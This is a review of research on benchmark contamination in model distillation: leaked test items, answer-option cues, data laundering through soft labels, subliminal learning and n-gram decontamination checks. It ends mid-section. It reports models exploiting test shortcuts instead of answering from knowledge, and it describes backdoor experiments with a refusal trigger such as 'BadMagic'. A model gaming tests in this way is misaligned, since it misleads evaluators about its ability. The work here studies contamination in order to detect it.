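All three differences are statistically significant. Another set of models trained on four exact copies of each seen mystery instead of semantic duplicates. The two Qwen models in that set scored 99% and 100% on the seen half, which would make any evaluator suspicious. With semantic duplicates they scored 74% and 78%, only a few points above their unseen scores, so the leak was much harder to notice.

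The result is less certain for Olmo 3 than for the Qwen models. Olmo 3's clean and contaminated versions were equally accurate after five passes through the data, and part of the later gap came from a fall in the clean version's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated Qwen3 model also improved slightly on TrueDetective, which suggests that some of what it learned transferred.

The word "natural" may fit MuSR less well than MBPP. Short Python functions are common online, so MBPP tasks have many duplicates, but the search found none for MuSR. The rate is low for each mystery, but because all 125 had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the contaminated data and none of the clean data. The base models initially scored 50% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects, so some of the 10 to 11 points may come from learning how to approach an unfamiliar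 kind of question. Training another group on 500 new mysteries, built from trees unrelated to the test, would show how much.

### How much does the teacher matter?

In an appendix, Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the first MuSR experiment with a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which solved 84.0% of the original mysteries, compared with 91.6% for Opus 4.5. After three passes through the data, students of Opus scored between 85.8% and 87.1%, and students of GPT-4.1 mini scored between 81.3% and 82.5%. For each kind of duplicate, the students of Opus scored 4 to 5 points higher.

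Either teacher was enough to produce most of the gain, since even the weaker one raised the student's score by at least 15 points. A developer can therefore get a large increase from leaked questions without using a frontier model to answer them.

The comparison does not show whether either teacher had memorized MuSR. The benchmark was public before both models came out, and a teacher that had memorized the answers would also write more correct traces. One faint hint of memorization is that GPT-4.1 mini solved 84.0% of the original mysteries but only 79.8% and 76.4% of two rewritten sets. The originals may have been in its training data, or the rewritten stories may be harder to follow.

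### Cues in the answer options

A student can also learn patterns in the answer options of multiple-choice tests. The correct option may be longer or more detailed than the others, or have a different form, and a student can use such a cue to pick it without understanding the question.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K. The tenth is "0" with no unit, and it is correct because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The model Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K and chose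 the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. A model could have answered correctly without knowing any physics by picking the only option without a unit.

To measure how common such cues are, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question in training or testing. Qwen3-4B is about the size of the models that developers use as students. On held-out items, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%, and 39% on MMLU, the older four-option test that MMLU-Pro extends, where guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the correct one easier to spot.

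Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options. Fine-tuning on the options of other MMLU-Pro questions added the other 18 points. This is a purer case of shallow generalization than MuSR, because the model cannot have learned how to answer the questions from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that can use these cues may not use them when it also sees the question.

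There is less evidence for GPQA. Its writers took explicit measures against such cues, and Chandak and colleagues report no options-only score for it. They do report one for SuperGPQA, a much larger test that other researchers built with the help of language models to extend GPQA's approach. The fine-tuned model scored 34%, against 10% for guessing. A similar score can't be assumed for GPQA, because human experts wrote its options.

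### Shortcuts in WMDP

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. When they showed three open models the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Leakage is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its reported training data end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

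All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If they had been guessing independently, they would all have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues call the 405 the shortcut questions and score the remaining 868 separately. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, gets 72.4% on the full set, 89.1% on the shortcut questions and 64.6% on the rest.

Cues probably don't explain all of that gap. A model that knows some biology can recognise a true statement among false ones without seeing the question, so the 405 probably include many questions that are simply easy. A better test uses a model that knows very little about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained one from scratch on data from which they had removed documents containing terms related to hazardous biology. It scored 49.1% on the shortcut questions, nearly twice what guessing would give, and 34.7% on the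 others. Their ordinary model scored 73.3% and 43.2%. Test-taking cues therefore seem to help a good deal on the shortcut questions, even when a model has little relevant knowledge.

They also checked whether general practice at multiple-choice questions raises the score. Training on almost 99,000 documents from MMLU's training set, with the relevant biology filtered out, added about 2 points on the 868 remaining questions for both the ordinary model and a filtered one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so there may be no real effect. The models had already seen millions of instruction examples, including many multiple-choice questions, and a student without that background might gain more. These results cover only the biology part of WMDP. Its security questions cover different subjects and reflect different authors' habits, so their options may contain more or fewer cues.

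### What reasoning models do with the options

A reasoning model can use multiple-choice options in more ways than a model that answers at once. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The prompts showed the options from the start, only after the model had reasoned about the question, or not at all. Multiple-choice scores still predicted free-text performance well when the model had to reason before it saw the options. When large models could reason with the options in view, they did significantly better than in free text.

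Raman and colleagues express the excess as a number. Let k be the number of options, A_MC the multiple-choice accuracy and A_FT the accuracy in free text. A model that knows a share A_FT of the answers and guesses the rest should score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. Exploitation is whatever it scores beyond that:

E = A_MC − [ A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k ]

Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond and asked for free-text answers, keeping the 126 questions that two human annotators considered answerable in that form. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best scored 60%. Under the formula, a model that scores 60% in free text should score 70% with four options. If the drop is in percentage points, the best model must have scored above 80% with the options, so more than 10 points came from using them in some way other than blind guessing.

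Small students need much less than that to show a gain. Suppose a student that guesses on every four-option question learns to rule out one wrong option on 60% of them. Its chance of answering those correctly rises from one in four to one in three, which raises its expected score from 25% to 30%, a gain as large as many that developers report.

Whether this counts as skill depends on how the student rules out the option. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and classified the strategies in 180 of the traces. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, or tried to infer the question. On ARC, a school science test, when a model guessed at the question and then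 answered correctly, it had guessed the original question 83% of the time. Balepur and colleagues regard much of this as legitimate reasoning from partial knowledge.

They add that they can't rule out leakage. A model that has memorized a test could also reconstruct a question from its options, and the trace would look like clever inference. An options-only score therefore reflects a mix of cues in the options, partial knowledge and possibly memorization.

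### Can traces pass on test-taking habits?

A teacher may write test-taking strategies into its traces, such as noting that three options are implausible or that one is the odd one out before choosing an answer. The student trains on these steps as much as on any others. It can also learn cues that the teacher never mentions, such as answer length if the correct answers in its training data tend to be longer.

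Nobody appears to have tested whether a student learns to exploit cues in the answer options from a teacher's traces. A direct test would train one student on traces that use these cues and another on traces that solve the same questions without them, then compare how well the two students do when they see only the answer options.

Related results make such a transfer plausible. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) reports that shuffling the words of the teacher's reasoning made little difference to the student's performance when the reasoning came after the answer in the training text, but sharply reduced accuracy when it came first, as it does in today's traces. Students evidently learn something from the order of a trace that precedes the answer, and this could include a habit of elimination. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought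 Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) addresses a related concern, that students link questions directly to answers and neglect the reasoning between them. It trains students to correct faulty reasoning as well as to imitate sound reasoning, but it does not deal with option cues.

Other habits also seem to change during distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. That comparison alone cannot show whether the students copied the habit from the teacher or acquired it while learning to reason.

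Chandak and colleagues' rankings also hint that distilled students may rely more on the answer options. When they replaced multiple choice with free-text answers on MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B, a student of DeepSeek's R1, fell considerably in the ranking. So did Gemma 3 27B, another model trained by distillation. But the models differ in many other ways, and the largest falls on GPQA Diamond were those of WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout. Raman and colleagues tested three students of R1 as well as Llama 3.3 70B, the starting model for the largest student. Comparing E for that pair would be an easy first step, although a higher value for the student could come from its longer reasoning rather than from a habit of R1's.

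### Is practice on similar questions just learning?

People prepare for exams by working through past exams, and few would call that cheating. A student model that practises on questions like those in the test may be doing the same. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this objection, that developers may no longer care whether a model generalizes far beyond its training data if they can bring every common task into that data. A model that has practised everything its users ask for is useful even if its generalization is shallow.

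They reply that developers should then say so, because readers take a benchmark score as evidence about questions the model has not practised. They also doubt that even perfect interpolation between known examples is as good in practice as handling new kinds of problem.

The disagreement is partly about what the score is supposed to measure. The 20-point gain on unseen mysteries is real if a developer claims only that the student solves MuSR-type murder mysteries, but most of it may be inflation if the claim is about reasoning in general. Inflation from option cues is less disputable, because no user of a chemistry model will supply four candidate answers with one conspicuously longer than the rest.

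Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP results come closest to separating ordinary learning from leakage by experiment. Both groups of students practised the same tasks. Students trained on the benchmark's own items improved on those items but hardly at all on unseen tasks, and their HumanEval score fell by 6 points. Students trained on varied alternative solutions improved less on the seen tasks but gained 7 points on unseen ones and almost 12 on a benchmark by other authors. The standard errors are large enough that the exact figures need replication before anyone relies on them. For a science test, the equivalent would be a second set of questions in the same fields, written by different people and easy enough that the student starts well above chance.

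## Can a student inherit test knowledge from data that contains no test items?

In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, the students trained on test questions, rewritten versions of them, or texts close to them. In data laundering, the student trains on something unrelated, such as medical exam questions or lists of numbers, and only the teacher has seen the test. Published estimates of how much this can raise a score range from almost nothing to 48 percentage points. Differences in what the student receives from its teacher and in how well the student could already do the task probably explain much of that range.

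### A two-layer model that scored 74% on GPQA

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji first trained teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond until they got at least 92.9% right. They then trained students on questions from elsewhere: either MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, or RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams. The students never saw a GPQA question. Their loss was

L = (1 − α)·L_hard + α·L_soft

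L_hard is the usual cross-entropy with the correct answer in MedMCQA or RACE. L_soft is either the mean squared error or the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's scores for the answer options. Training uses only L_hard at α = 0 and only L_soft at α = 1.

The students were small versions of BERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019, and the newer Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their GPQA Diamond scores were:

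| Student | Contaminated teacher | Distilled on MedMCQA (%) | Distilled on RACE (%) | Clean baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9 | 69.2 | 25.8 |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.4 | 46.4 | 25.8 |
| BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 69.7 | 32.8 | – |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.0 | 35.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3 | 41.1 | – |
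| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4 | 35.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9 | 32.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 30.4 | – |

A two-layer BERT has no knowledge of graduate chemistry and scores at chance after ordinary training on either dataset, so nearly all of its 48-point gain is inflation. The gain brought its score close to the 77.3% of o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time.

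The evidence is much weaker for the Llama students, which are more like the models that developers distill today. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji don't report how a Llama student scores before training or after training on MedMCQA without the contaminated teacher. A pretrained Llama model may well score above 25%, so we can't tell how much of the students' 30% to 39% came from the leak. Runs at α = 0 would have supplied the baseline, but the published ones cover only the two-layer models.

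### How soft labels carry memorized answers

To find out what the distillation data contributed, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji corrupted MedMCQA in steps and retrained the two-layer BERT each time. With intact questions, it scored 74.7% in that series. When they replaced every answer option with random characters, it scored 56.6%. With random characters in the questions too, it still scored 49.0%. The score fell to 28.7% only when every question and option consisted of one repeated letter. That is little more than one standard error above the 25% expected from guessing, though they call it above random.

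The student evidently doesn't need meaningful questions. It learns to imitate the rule by which the teacher turns a piece of text into scores, and that rule includes whatever the teacher memorized. Behrens and Zdeborová studied the same effect in networks simple enough to analyse. One of their cases is a linear classifier, which gives an input x the score

z = w · x

and picks one of two labels according to the sign of z. Suppose that x and w each consist of 1,600 numbers, and that a teacher has memorized random labels for 2,000 inputs. A student that receives the teacher's exact scores for 1,600 of these inputs has 1,600 equations for 1,600 unknown weights. Solving them gives w, and with it the labels of the remaining 400 inputs. A student that receives only the labels learns nothing about those 400, because the labels are random.

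Larger networks don't allow such a clean solution, but students can still learn some of what the teacher memorized. In one experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová had a small network memorize points in a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. Students that trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points got about 50% of the others right. Students that trained on the plain labels got about 30%, roughly chance.

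Another experiment used addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to zero at 113 as hours do at 12. The teacher memorized 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and its training stopped before it learned the rule. With enough soft labels, students of this teacher correctly answered all the memorized sums that were missing from their training data. On sums the teacher had not memorized, they did no better than the teacher. Laundering on a benchmark would look the same, with high scores on the leaked items and no matching skill on new ones.

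Students can still gain test knowledge when the teacher's influence is weak or indirect. When the teacher's scores made up only a tenth of the loss (α = 0.1), the two-layer BERT in Mansurov, Sakip and Aji's study still scored 48.5% with the squared-error loss and 32.3% with KL divergence. It scored 49.0% after distillation on only 500 MedMCQA questions. They also trained a chain of students, each taught by the one before, and the fifth scored 72.2% at α = 1.

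None of these students learned from text, though. Even at α = 0, the labels came from MedMCQA, not the teacher, so the study never tested what a student can inherit from only the teacher's chosen answers. Behrens and Zdeborová's modular-addition experiment suggests that a student would inherit much less from answers alone. When they produced the soft labels at a high temperature, the memorized sums leaked, but at a low temperature, where soft labels are nearly plain answers, the students' performance no longer depended on which teacher they had.

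### Smaller effects on ordinary classification tasks

Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, measured laundering on eight classification benchmarks and found much less of it. Laundering raised accuracy less than direct training on the test did on every benchmark, and the increase was statistically significant on only two. They conclude that distillation mostly removes test knowledge, and that a developer could use it to clean up after a leak.

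According to Papernotes' machine-written summary of *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, the researchers trained two BERT teachers for each benchmark. One was a clean control, and the other was contaminated by replacing some ordinary items in its training set with an equal number of test items. Each teacher then passed soft labels to a smaller student, always on clean training data.

According to the same summary, Luo and colleagues criticize *Data Laundering* for creating its two-layer BERT by cutting layers from a trained twelve-layer model, which left a student that performed so close to chance that its results are hard to tell from noise. They also criticize it for not comparing laundering with direct contamination.

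The first criticism is partly right. The 48-point difference on 198 questions can't be noise, because it is about eleven standard errors and repeated runs varied by less than a point. But a model with most of its layers missing has little ability of its own to interfere with the teacher's signal, so the size of its gain is a poor guide to what an intact model would inherit.

The published scores also allow the missing comparison between laundering and direct contamination. Training directly on the test raised the two-layer BERT's score from 25.8% to 95.5%, and the laundered student achieved about 70% of that gain. For the two-layer GPT-2, the share was about 22%. Laundering was weaker than direct contamination in that study too, though how much weaker depended heavily on the model.

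Luo and colleagues also compared how much a model gains on each test item from seeing it and from having a contaminated teacher. The two gains were only weakly correlated, from which they infer that laundering is a separate effect and not simply a diluted form of contamination. Laundering appeared mainly on benchmarks whose training data differ markedly from their test data. When they artificially widened this gap on two benchmarks where laundering had been negligible, the effect became more significant.

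This seems to contradict *Data Laundering*, where the dataset closer to GPQA leaked more. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji found 47 pairs of similar questions between MedMCQA and GPQA, but only two between RACE and GPQA. In all eight pairings of teacher and student, the student trained on MedMCQA scored higher on GPQA than the one trained on RACE.

Both results make sense if the training data teach the task and also transmit the leak. In an ordinary classification benchmark, training data that resemble the test let a clean student answer most items correctly, so a leak can add little. On GPQA, the clean two-layer students scored at chance whichever dataset they used, so the data could help only by transmitting the leak, and the closer dataset transmitted it better. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, Luo and colleagues' reassuring averages are weaker evidence about GPQA, because small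 students start near chance on it and their distillation data may differ greatly from it.

### A small leak in a search-ranking teacher

Search engines use language models to rank documents by relevance, and developers distill these models to make them faster. In *Training on the Test Model*, Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) tested whether contaminating a teacher model with a small amount of test data also contaminates the students distilled from it. They trained clean and contaminated teachers on MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Bing users with passages from the web. Test data made up less than 0.1% of the contaminated teachers' training examples. They then distilled each teacher into students using three methods. Two train the student to match the teacher's relevance scores, while the third, RankNet, trains it to match only the order in which the teacher ranks documents.

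The results below are nDCG@10 scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how well the first ten documents agree with human relevance ratings. Each cell shows the clean score first and the contaminated score second.

| Model | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.701 → 0.740 | 0.700 → 0.688 | 0.590 → 0.746 |
| Student, MarginMSE | 0.712 → 0.728 | 0.719 → 0.719 | 0.610 → 0.690 |
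| Student, KL divergence | 0.704 → 0.707 | 0.704 → 0.713 | 0.606 → 0.657 |
| Student, RankNet | 0.698 → 0.715 | 0.705 → 0.686 | 0.604 → 0.718 |

The TREC COVID students kept between a third and three quarters of their teacher's gain. On the 2020 test, the leak did not help the teacher, so the teacher had little gain to pass on. The pattern also fits Luo and colleagues' finding about distance. TREC COVID consists of medical queries and articles, far from most Bing searches, while the other two tests use the same web passages as the training data.

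Part of the COVID gain may be real. Students whose teachers had seen one of the other two tests also improved slightly on TREC COVID, from 0.606 to 0.612 in one case and 0.623 in the other, presumably because carefully rated examples are good training material in general. The same kind of student reached 0.657 when its teacher had seen TREC COVID, so most of the increase was specific to the leaked test. The gain did not extend to mean average precision, which takes more of the ranking into account and fell from 0.161 to 0.084 for that student. It also fell for the student's teacher. Kalal and colleagues tested each student for significance against the clean teacher, not the corresponding clean student, so they did not test whether the differences between students were significant.

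RankNet produced the largest transfer on TREC COVID, although it never uses the teacher's scores. Developers often use this method with closed models, which can return a ranking but not the scores behind it. A small leak can therefore reach the student through the teacher's outputs without scores, at least in ranking. However, rankings of several documents for each of a great many queries contain more information about the teacher than one sampled answer per question would.

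### Unrelated text from teachers trained on GPQA

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues tested plain text from generative models, which is much closer to how developers distill today. They trained two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma 4 model, to output only the correct letter for each question in GPQA Main. The teachers then scored 56.6% and 64.6% on Diamond, a subset of Main. Each teacher answered 3,000 general questions from Dolly, an open instruction dataset, and continued 3,000 lists of random numbers. A typical list began "762, 352, 147, 287".

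The students trained on these outputs either as text or, in separate runs, by matching the teacher's probabilities for the same text. No run included a GPQA question, option or answer letter. The changes in the students' Diamond scores, in percentage points, were:

| Student | Score before (%) | Numbers, text | Numbers, soft labels | Dolly, text | Dolly, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
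| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | +3.5 | +3.0 | +5.1 | +3.5 |
| Gemma-4B | 29.3 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 25.3 | +4.0 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.5 |

Fifteen of the sixteen changes are positive, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Each change comes from a single training run, and the largest, 6.6 points, amounts to 13 questions. It would barely reach significance in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5, and the others would not. The results also aren't independent, because all sixteen use the same 198 questions and the four for each student are measured against the same starting score. A student that scored low by chance before distillation would therefore appear to improve in all four columns.

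A clean-teacher control addresses some of these problems. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues ran one for GPQA and one for ARC-Challenge, a school science test, with Qwen3-0.6B as the student and the original Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher. Before any distillation, the student scored 26.3% on GPQA and 50.0% on ARC-Challenge.

| Distillation data | GPQA: clean teacher (%) | GPQA: benchmark teacher (%) | Difference | ARC: clean teacher (%) | ARC: benchmark teacher (%) | Difference |
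|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 28.3 | 29.8 | 1.5 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 8.9 |
| Numbers, soft labels | 28.3 | 29.3 | 1.0 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 3.5 |
| Dolly, text | 26.3 | 31.3 | 5.1 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.0 |
| Dolly, soft labels | 25.8 | 29.8 | 4.0 | 49.0 | 56.7 | 7.7 |

With number lists, a teacher that had never trained on GPQA raised the student's score by 2 points, more than half the gain from the contaminated teacher. The contaminated teacher's advantage was three questions for text and two for soft labels, far too few to support the claim that benchmark knowledge passes through number sequences. The Dolly results are more suggestive, with advantages of ten and eight questions, but these are still within the sampling error of a single pair of runs.

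### Why the ARC gains are not leakage

The ARC results are statistically much more reliable. The test has 1,172 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and differences of 8 or 9 points are well beyond chance. But the ARC teacher trained on the benchmark's training split and never saw the test questions, so Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues call this result task-knowledge transfer rather than laundering.

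Any advantage a student inherits may be a readiness to answer by letter rather than knowledge of science. The benchmark teachers had been trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the clean teacher had not. The students' scores depended on which letter they assigned the highest probability, so a student that somehow picked up this readiness could score higher without gaining any knowledge of science. Such a gain counts as real, not as leakage.

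Two of the ARC results fit this explanation. Training on ARC raised the Qwen teacher's score by only 6.9 points, yet training on lists of numbers from that teacher raised the smaller Qwen student's score by 6.3. The lists probably did not convey nearly as much science as the teacher had learned from 1,119 science questions.

The Gemma models, on the other hand, gained almost nothing. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, which is reasonable for Gemma-4B, since it started at 89.4%, but doesn't explain Gemma-2B, which started at 77.8% with a teacher at 88.6% and gained at most 0.3 points. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher learned nothing measurable from ARC, since its score fell slightly after training.

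The GPQA control also fails to separate knowledge from format. A better control would use a clean teacher that had practised single-letter answers on another test. The researchers' ARC teachers are suitable because they never saw GPQA. If students of the ARC teacher improved on GPQA as much as students of the GPQA teacher did, leaked questions would not explain the gain.

Their backdoor experiments add to the doubt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the string "BadMagic" or a certain number. The teachers refused nearly every triggered request, but students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of them on average, no more than untrained models did. With soft labels, the rate for one student reached 85.5%.

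Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues explain that a backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, so it leaves ordinary text unchanged, whereas training on a benchmark seems to leave a broader trace. But a memorized answer is also conditional, since it matters only when its question comes up. If text fails to transmit one conditional behaviour, it probably won't transmit 198 memorized answers well either. A broader trace sounds more like a general change in how the model handles multiple-choice questions, which is not test knowledge.

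### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

The idea that number lists can carry hidden information comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from teacher-written data that seem unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers make a teacher strongly prefer one animal and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. The student then names that animal as its favourite more often.

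One explanation requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. Let θ₀ be those weights, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on any input differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by

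δ = η JᵀJΔ, so that Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from Δ, whatever the input. Training on number lists therefore moves the student a little in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, its derivatives also differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much it matters that teacher and student share a starting model. They used families of small open models whose versions differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data or both. Transfer was strong when teacher and student had the same starting model. In the Pythia family, 97% of student runs ended with a higher probability for the target animal than any control run. In those runs, the median increase over the matching control was 35 percentage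 points.

When the starting weights and the data order both differed, 19% of runs exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different architectures, 14% of runs did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. These rates are still far above chance, so shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary, though they make a very large difference when the student learns from text.

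Results were different with soft labels. Students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token of it, a method that is becoming more common in practice. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and models that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage.

The GPQA results for number lists don't look much like subliminal learning, which should give a clear advantage to students that start from the same weights as their teachers. Two of the four students did, and the other two couldn't, because they were smaller models. When used as text, the number lists raised scores by an average of 2.5 points for the students with shared weights and 3.8 points for the smaller students. The difference is well within the noise, but it doesn't support a mechanism that depends on shared weights.

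A preference is also very different from a set of answers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, which kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A table of frequencies can plausibly convey one general preference, such as a liking for bears, but it is harder to see how it could convey the correct options for 198 unrelated questions.

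*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), casts doubt even on the transfer of preferences. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. When tested with the system prompt used in training, one student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Without that prompt, the student named it in 12.9% of its answers.

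Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues trained all the weights of their student models on number prompts, then tested them on multiple-choice questions. Nief and colleagues' evidence suggests that subliminal learning should have been weak or absent under those conditions. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect can occur without LoRA. The results may disagree because of differences in model size and training settings such as the learning rate, which strongly influence the effect.

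### A closed teacher from another model family

A developer who distills from a closed model usually receives only text, and the student usually comes from a different model family with different starting weights. Nobody appears to have tested whether test answers can be laundered under these conditions. In the closest experiments, the two-layer BERT received exact scores from a teacher of its own kind, and the students of GPQA-trained teachers came from their teachers' model families. Tang and colleagues used teachers and students from different families but measured only preferences, which mostly moved by a point or two.

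The ranking experiments suggest that a leak can cross from one kind of model to another. Kalal and colleagues also trained students built on BERT from teachers built on ELECTRA, another language model. On TREC COVID, the BERT students of the contaminated teacher scored 0.672 to 0.685, well above the clean teacher's 0.590, but the researchers report no clean BERT student for comparison. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. Reasoning traces are natural language too, and they can hold far more content than lists of numbers.

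Even so, test knowledge passed on through text alone probably adds little to a student's GPQA score when the teacher is closed and unrelated to the student. In the most relevant experiment, the contaminated teachers were deliberately trained on the test and belonged to the same model family as their students. Yet for the one student with a clean-teacher control, the contaminated teacher's largest advantage on GPQA was 5.1 points, which is within the noise. The effect should be smaller with a commercial teacher whose trillions of training tokens happened to include some of the questions. A large increase is more likely to come from copied or reworded questions in the distillation set.

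The risk is greater for developers who distill from open models. They can use soft labels, and they often choose a teacher from the same family as the student so that both divide text into the same tokens. They are also better able to measure the leak directly, at least when the teacher's developer has released the version from before a suspect stage of training. They can then distill a second student from that version and compare the two students.

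## How are distillation sets checked for test items, and what do the checks miss?

To keep a benchmark out of a distillation set, a developer has to compare the test items with the training records, each of which holds a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. Every check searches for records that resemble a test item, and the checks differ mainly in what counts as a resemblance. None can detect data laundering, because it leaves no test content in the text.

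GPQA's authors ask people not to post its questions, so the item below is fictional, and far easier than a real one:

*A gas sample at 300 kelvin occupies 2 litres. What volume does it occupy at 450 kelvin if the pressure stays constant?* The options are 1 litre, 3 litres, 4 litres and 6 litres.

The answer is 3 litres, because at constant pressure a gas's volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. Suppose that the item has reached a distillation set in one of these forms:

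- A verbatim copy.
- The same text with new numbers: 250 kelvin, 5 litres and 400 kelvin.
- A paraphrase: "Someone warms two litres of gas from 300 K to 450 K at constant pressure. What is the final volume?"
- A restatement inside a trace: "So a gas sample at 300 kelvin occupies 2 litres, and I need the volume at 450 kelvin if the pressure stays constant."

The set also contains a question the developer wants to keep: "A gas sample at 300 kelvin occupies 2 litres. What volume does it occupy at 300 kelvin if the pressure doubles?" It looks much like the test item but depends on a different gas law, and its answer is 1 litre.

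### Shared runs of words

The most common check looks for n-grams, usually runs of 13 words, that appear in both a test item and a training record. It works as follows:

1. Normalize all the text, for example by putting it in lower case and removing punctuation.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words in each test item. An item of w words has w − 12 such runs, or none if w is below 13.
3. Store the runs in a lookup table.
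4. Go through the training text and look up each of its 13-word runs in the table.
5. Flag any record with enough matches.

This check takes very little compute, because the work grows only with the length of the training text. Nguyen, May and colleagues (*MixtureVitae*, 2025) ran such a check on all 346 million documents of a training corpus that includes a good deal of reasoning data.

The gas question has 22 words, so it contains ten 13-grams. A verbatim copy matches all ten, but the version with new numbers matches none, because the numbers are the fifth, eighth and sixteenth words and every run of 13 words includes at least one of them. If only the 450 had changed, three runs would still match. The paraphrase shares no two consecutive words with the original. The restatement in the trace shares runs of nine and eight words, so a search for 8-grams would find it but a search for 13-grams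 would not.

A 13-gram check can miss a short question even when it is copied exactly. "Which organelle makes most of the ATP in a muscle cell?" has only 11 words, so it contains no 13-grams. If the developer includes the options (mitochondrion, ribosome, lysosome, nucleus), the item has 15 words and three 13-grams. But all three contain the first two options in that order, so a copy that lists the ribosome first would match none of them.

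Normalization can make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues remove common words such as "the" and "at" so that matches depend on words with more content. They also ignore runs that appear in a benchmark's own training split, and they flag a document only if it shares at least three different 13-grams with the test and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams. Removing a typical list of common words leaves the gas question with 14 words, and therefore only two 13-grams, so a verbatim copy could not be flagged unless it included the options.

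### Shared characters and edit similarity

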